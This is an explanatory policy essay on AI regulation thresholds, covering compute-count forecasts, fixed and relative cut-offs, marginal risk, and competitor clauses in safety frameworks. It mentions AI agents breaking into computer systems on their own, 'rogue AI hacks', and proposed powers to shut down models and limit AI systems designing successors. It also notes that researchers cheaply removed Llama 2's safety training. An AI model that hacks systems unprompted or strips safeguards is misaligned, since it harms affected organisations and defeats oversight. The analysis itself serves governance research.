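In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. They projected the total computing power available for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1 times a year. They then estimated how much of it would go into training released models, and divided that amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

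The table gives their median forecasts. The third column shows the differences between successive totals in the first column, for easier comparison with the last.

| Year | Total above 10^25 at year's end | Total above 10^26 at year's end | New models above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 40 | 16 |
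| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 48 | 15 |

By the end of 2028, the EU's fixed line at 10^25 FLOP would cover 165 models (90% interval: 103 to 306), and a line at 10^26 FLOP would cover 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148). A relative line would add about 15 models each year. The fixed-line figures are running totals, so comparing them with this yearly figure exaggerates the difference. In 2028 alone, the EU's line would add about three times as many models as the relative one.

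A steady workload would help a regulator with a fixed staff, but it follows largely from the forecast's assumptions. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest training run mostly uses between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute, with a middle value of about 16%. Models within a factor of ten of the largest together use about 90%. Under the size distribution they assume, these models average about 39% of the largest one's compute, so their number is roughly

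0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14.

This formula doesn't include the total amount of compute, so the count stays the same however fast compute grows, as long as the largest run keeps the same share. If that share fell to 5% because many companies were training huge models, the count would rise to about 46. At 50%, it would be about 5. A relative cut-off can therefore show how many models are close to the largest one, but not how much the largest runs have grown.

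The forecast is uncertain in other ways too. Its intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the researchers had fitted their forecasting model to data from those years. They also used a database of notable models, which leaves out some smaller ones. The predicted counts don't translate directly into legal workload. The EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, for example, but it might regulate a company that modified somebody else's model.

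Total risk rises with the number of models, even if each one meets a fixed safety limit. Suppose every model has a 0.1% chance per year of enabling a catastrophe and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe a year is then 2.3% with 23 models in use and 15% with 165. A government that cares about total risk has to lower the limit for each model as the number of models grows, or set a limit on the total as well.

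### Powerful models below the line

A fixed compute threshold can also miss models it should catch. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That figure includes training done after pre-training, according to a clarification reported in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it leaves little room for hidden compute.

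These models are below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, though many could still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations, for instance, is just under the state threshold but nine times the EU's. Anthropic may still have duties in California if it has trained even one model above 10^26. But the law requires a published report at release only for models above that threshold, so Anthropic would be publishing reports on the others voluntarily.

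A fixed compute limit becomes less suitable over time because growing training budgets push more models over it and better algorithms make the models just below it more dangerous. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Anthropic's policy uses as an example, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today will take only 10^26 a year from now and less than 10^25 after a little more than three years.

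A relative cut-off would not fix the second problem, which is that compute is an increasingly poor measure of capability. Suppose the largest training run in the world used 2 × 10^27 operations. A cut-off at one-tenth of that would be 2 × 10^26, which would exempt even more models than the state laws do. A company that got frontier performance from a small training run would be exempt because a less efficient competitor had used more compute.

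backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might need less compute than the monitors watch for. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the very strongest may have used more. Monitoring could still work if they did, though it would have less time to work if efficiency keeps improving.

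Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that compute should "set a floor, not a ceiling", which is probably the best use of it. A large training run should be enough to bring a model under scrutiny, but a developer that trains a model with little compute should still have to test it for dangerous capabilities if there are other reasons to expect them.

### The case for marginal risk

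Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what is already available. It is a relative measure, but it compares the model with the world as it is instead of ranking it.

The argument for a relative cut-off is that it accounts for what is already available. If anyone can already download a model that gives good advice on hacking, withholding a second, equally good one prevents very little hacking and deprives everyone else of its benefits. A developer that ignored what was already available could withhold a chatbot for giving information that anyone can find in a library book.

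Several companies use relative thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording in use at the start of 2026. Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta compares the cost of an attack with the price of similar services on the black market. Magic, a smaller developer, asks whether its model would make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure.

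Rising capabilities affect these comparisons differently. If "publicly available tools" include other companies' latest models, Amazon's baseline rises with the industry. The black-market price in Meta's comparison may fall as criminals adopt AI, which would make the threshold harder to cross. A baseline with a fixed date, like the 2023 models in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, stays the same.

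#### How small additions accumulate

Alaga and Chen (2025) object that comparing a model with its peers normalises rising danger. Suppose a determined attacker has a 1% chance of success with today's best model, and a company may release a new model if it adds no more than half a percentage point. Two companies take turns, and each release adds 0.4 points. After ten releases, the attacker's chance is 5%. Every release passed the test, and both companies measured the added risk correctly.

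An absolute limit of 2% would have stopped the third release, which raises the chance from 1.8% to 2.2%. A marginal test would also have stopped it if the test had always used the original 1% as its baseline and allowed a total increase of one percentage point.

#### Misuse and accidents

Marginal risk fits some kinds of harm much better than others. An attacker looking for advice can choose the most helpful model, so the danger depends mainly on the best one available. A second model of similar quality adds little danger, although it gives the attacker another set of safeguards to try to bypass.

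Accident risks, by contrast, add up across companies. If one company's AI agents have a 1% chance per year of breaking into computer systems on their own, a second company's equally unreliable agents roughly double the expected number of break-ins. The second company can't excuse its agents by saying that the first company's are just as bad. A framework that uses marginal risk for weapons advice therefore needs a different test for what the models might do on their own.

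Even for misuse, a competitor's model counts as "available" only if an attacker can get the dangerous help from it. A very capable model may be of little use to an attacker if it has good safeguards. But if its weights are published, an attacker may be able to remove those safeguards. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A fair baseline should therefore include downloadable models without their safeguards and hosted models with them.

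### Clauses about competitors

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

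Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The policy that replaced it in 2026 deals with competition mainly through separate recommendations for the industry.

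The argument for these clauses is that a careful company gains little by pausing while a careless one takes its customers. If the careful company loses influence, the world may even become less safe. The public acknowledgement also has some value, because outsiders at least learn that a standard has been lowered and can ask why.

OpenAI's conditions are better than an unconditional right to match competitors, but they don't set an upper limit on the danger. Suppose a competitor's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add another 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI could reasonably call that addition small even if 5% was already intolerable. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but this requires little if the other developer's safeguards are weak. If those safeguards stop half of all attacks, OpenAI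 would meet the requirement by stopping 51%.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of twelve companies measured risk relative to competitors, which "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". They also scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These findings are worse together because, without a stated absolute limit, outsiders can't tell an acceptable adjustment from a gradual decline in standards. A company with such a limit could use a competitor clause but would still have to explain why its total risk was above the limit. The researchers assessed documents, so their scores don't show how often companies would use this discretion.

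### Combining a fixed limit with a ranking

A regulator can use both kinds of threshold, with a fixed limit to decide which models may be released and a ranking to decide which ones get the closest scrutiny. Models that nobody has reviewed yet can wait, or they can be released with standard safeguards if those are enough to bring them below the limit, but the regulator shouldn't clear them just because they rank low.

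In the example, all ten later models exceeded the 0.1% limit, and the office could review only one. Suppose the office requires a standard set of safeguards that cuts each model's risk by 90%. The riskiest model then has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe, and the other nine have chances from 0.02% to 0.18%. Five models meet the limit and can proceed. The other five wait for the office, which can review them in order of risk.

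Toh and Jain propose a more elaborate combination. They sort AI systems into three tiers of access, from open educational models to frontier systems that only vetted organisations can use. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies. They also set a fixed boundary, above all three tiers, that no system should cross, whoever its users are.

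Taking the highest of several ratings is cautious, but it fills the top tier quickly. If each of the four criteria put 20% of systems in the top tier and the criteria were independent, 59% of systems would be there. If a general rise in capabilities increased the 20% to 40%, the share would be 87%. The criteria probably overlap, so the real shares would be lower, but regulators would still need a ranking within the top tier. The proposal is also untested, and the usefulness of its fixed boundary depends on how well someone can measure whether a system has crossed it.

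California may be moving towards fixed requirements. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's existing law did not apply to the OpenAI hack. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. Under the recommendations, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap AI systems' ability to design their own successors. These powers would let the state act against a model it judged dangerous, even if the model was no worse than its competitors.

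#### The evidence each part needs

| Part of the system | What it decides | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Which developers must test and report | An audited total of training operations, and tests of some models below the line |
| Ranking | Which models get reviewed first | Up-to-date scores that put the more dangerous models higher and still differ near the top |
| Marginal comparison | How much a release adds to the danger | A dated baseline, and proof that attackers can already get the same help |
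| Fixed limit | Which models may be released | An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, with a margin for error |

The fixed limit is the hardest to support. If a risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer has to show an estimated risk of 0.01% to be reasonably sure of meeting a 0.1% limit.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building such estimates with Bayesian networks, which break a harm down into linked events and assign each a probability that depends on the others. Their case study is phishing. In an invented example, a convincing phishing message fools 10% of recipients and an unconvincing one fools 2%. A model that writes convincing messages half the time then fools 6% of recipients. If it improves to 90% of the time, it fools 9.2%. The model's success rate at writing has risen by four-fifths but the harm by only about half, which a capability score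 alone wouldn't show.

Researchers can check these probabilities against real attacks for phishing but not for an engineered pandemic, so the pandemic estimate would depend heavily on expert judgement. A network at least makes each assumption visible, and a critic can change one number and see whether the model still meets the limit.

A compute line is much easier to check. Suppose a regulator tests 30 models chosen at random from a large number below the line and finds none above the risk limit. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the exempt models exceed the limit. Finding one would be a reason to lower the line or add another test. The regulator would have to repeat this sampling regularly, because better algorithms keep changing what a small training run can produce.
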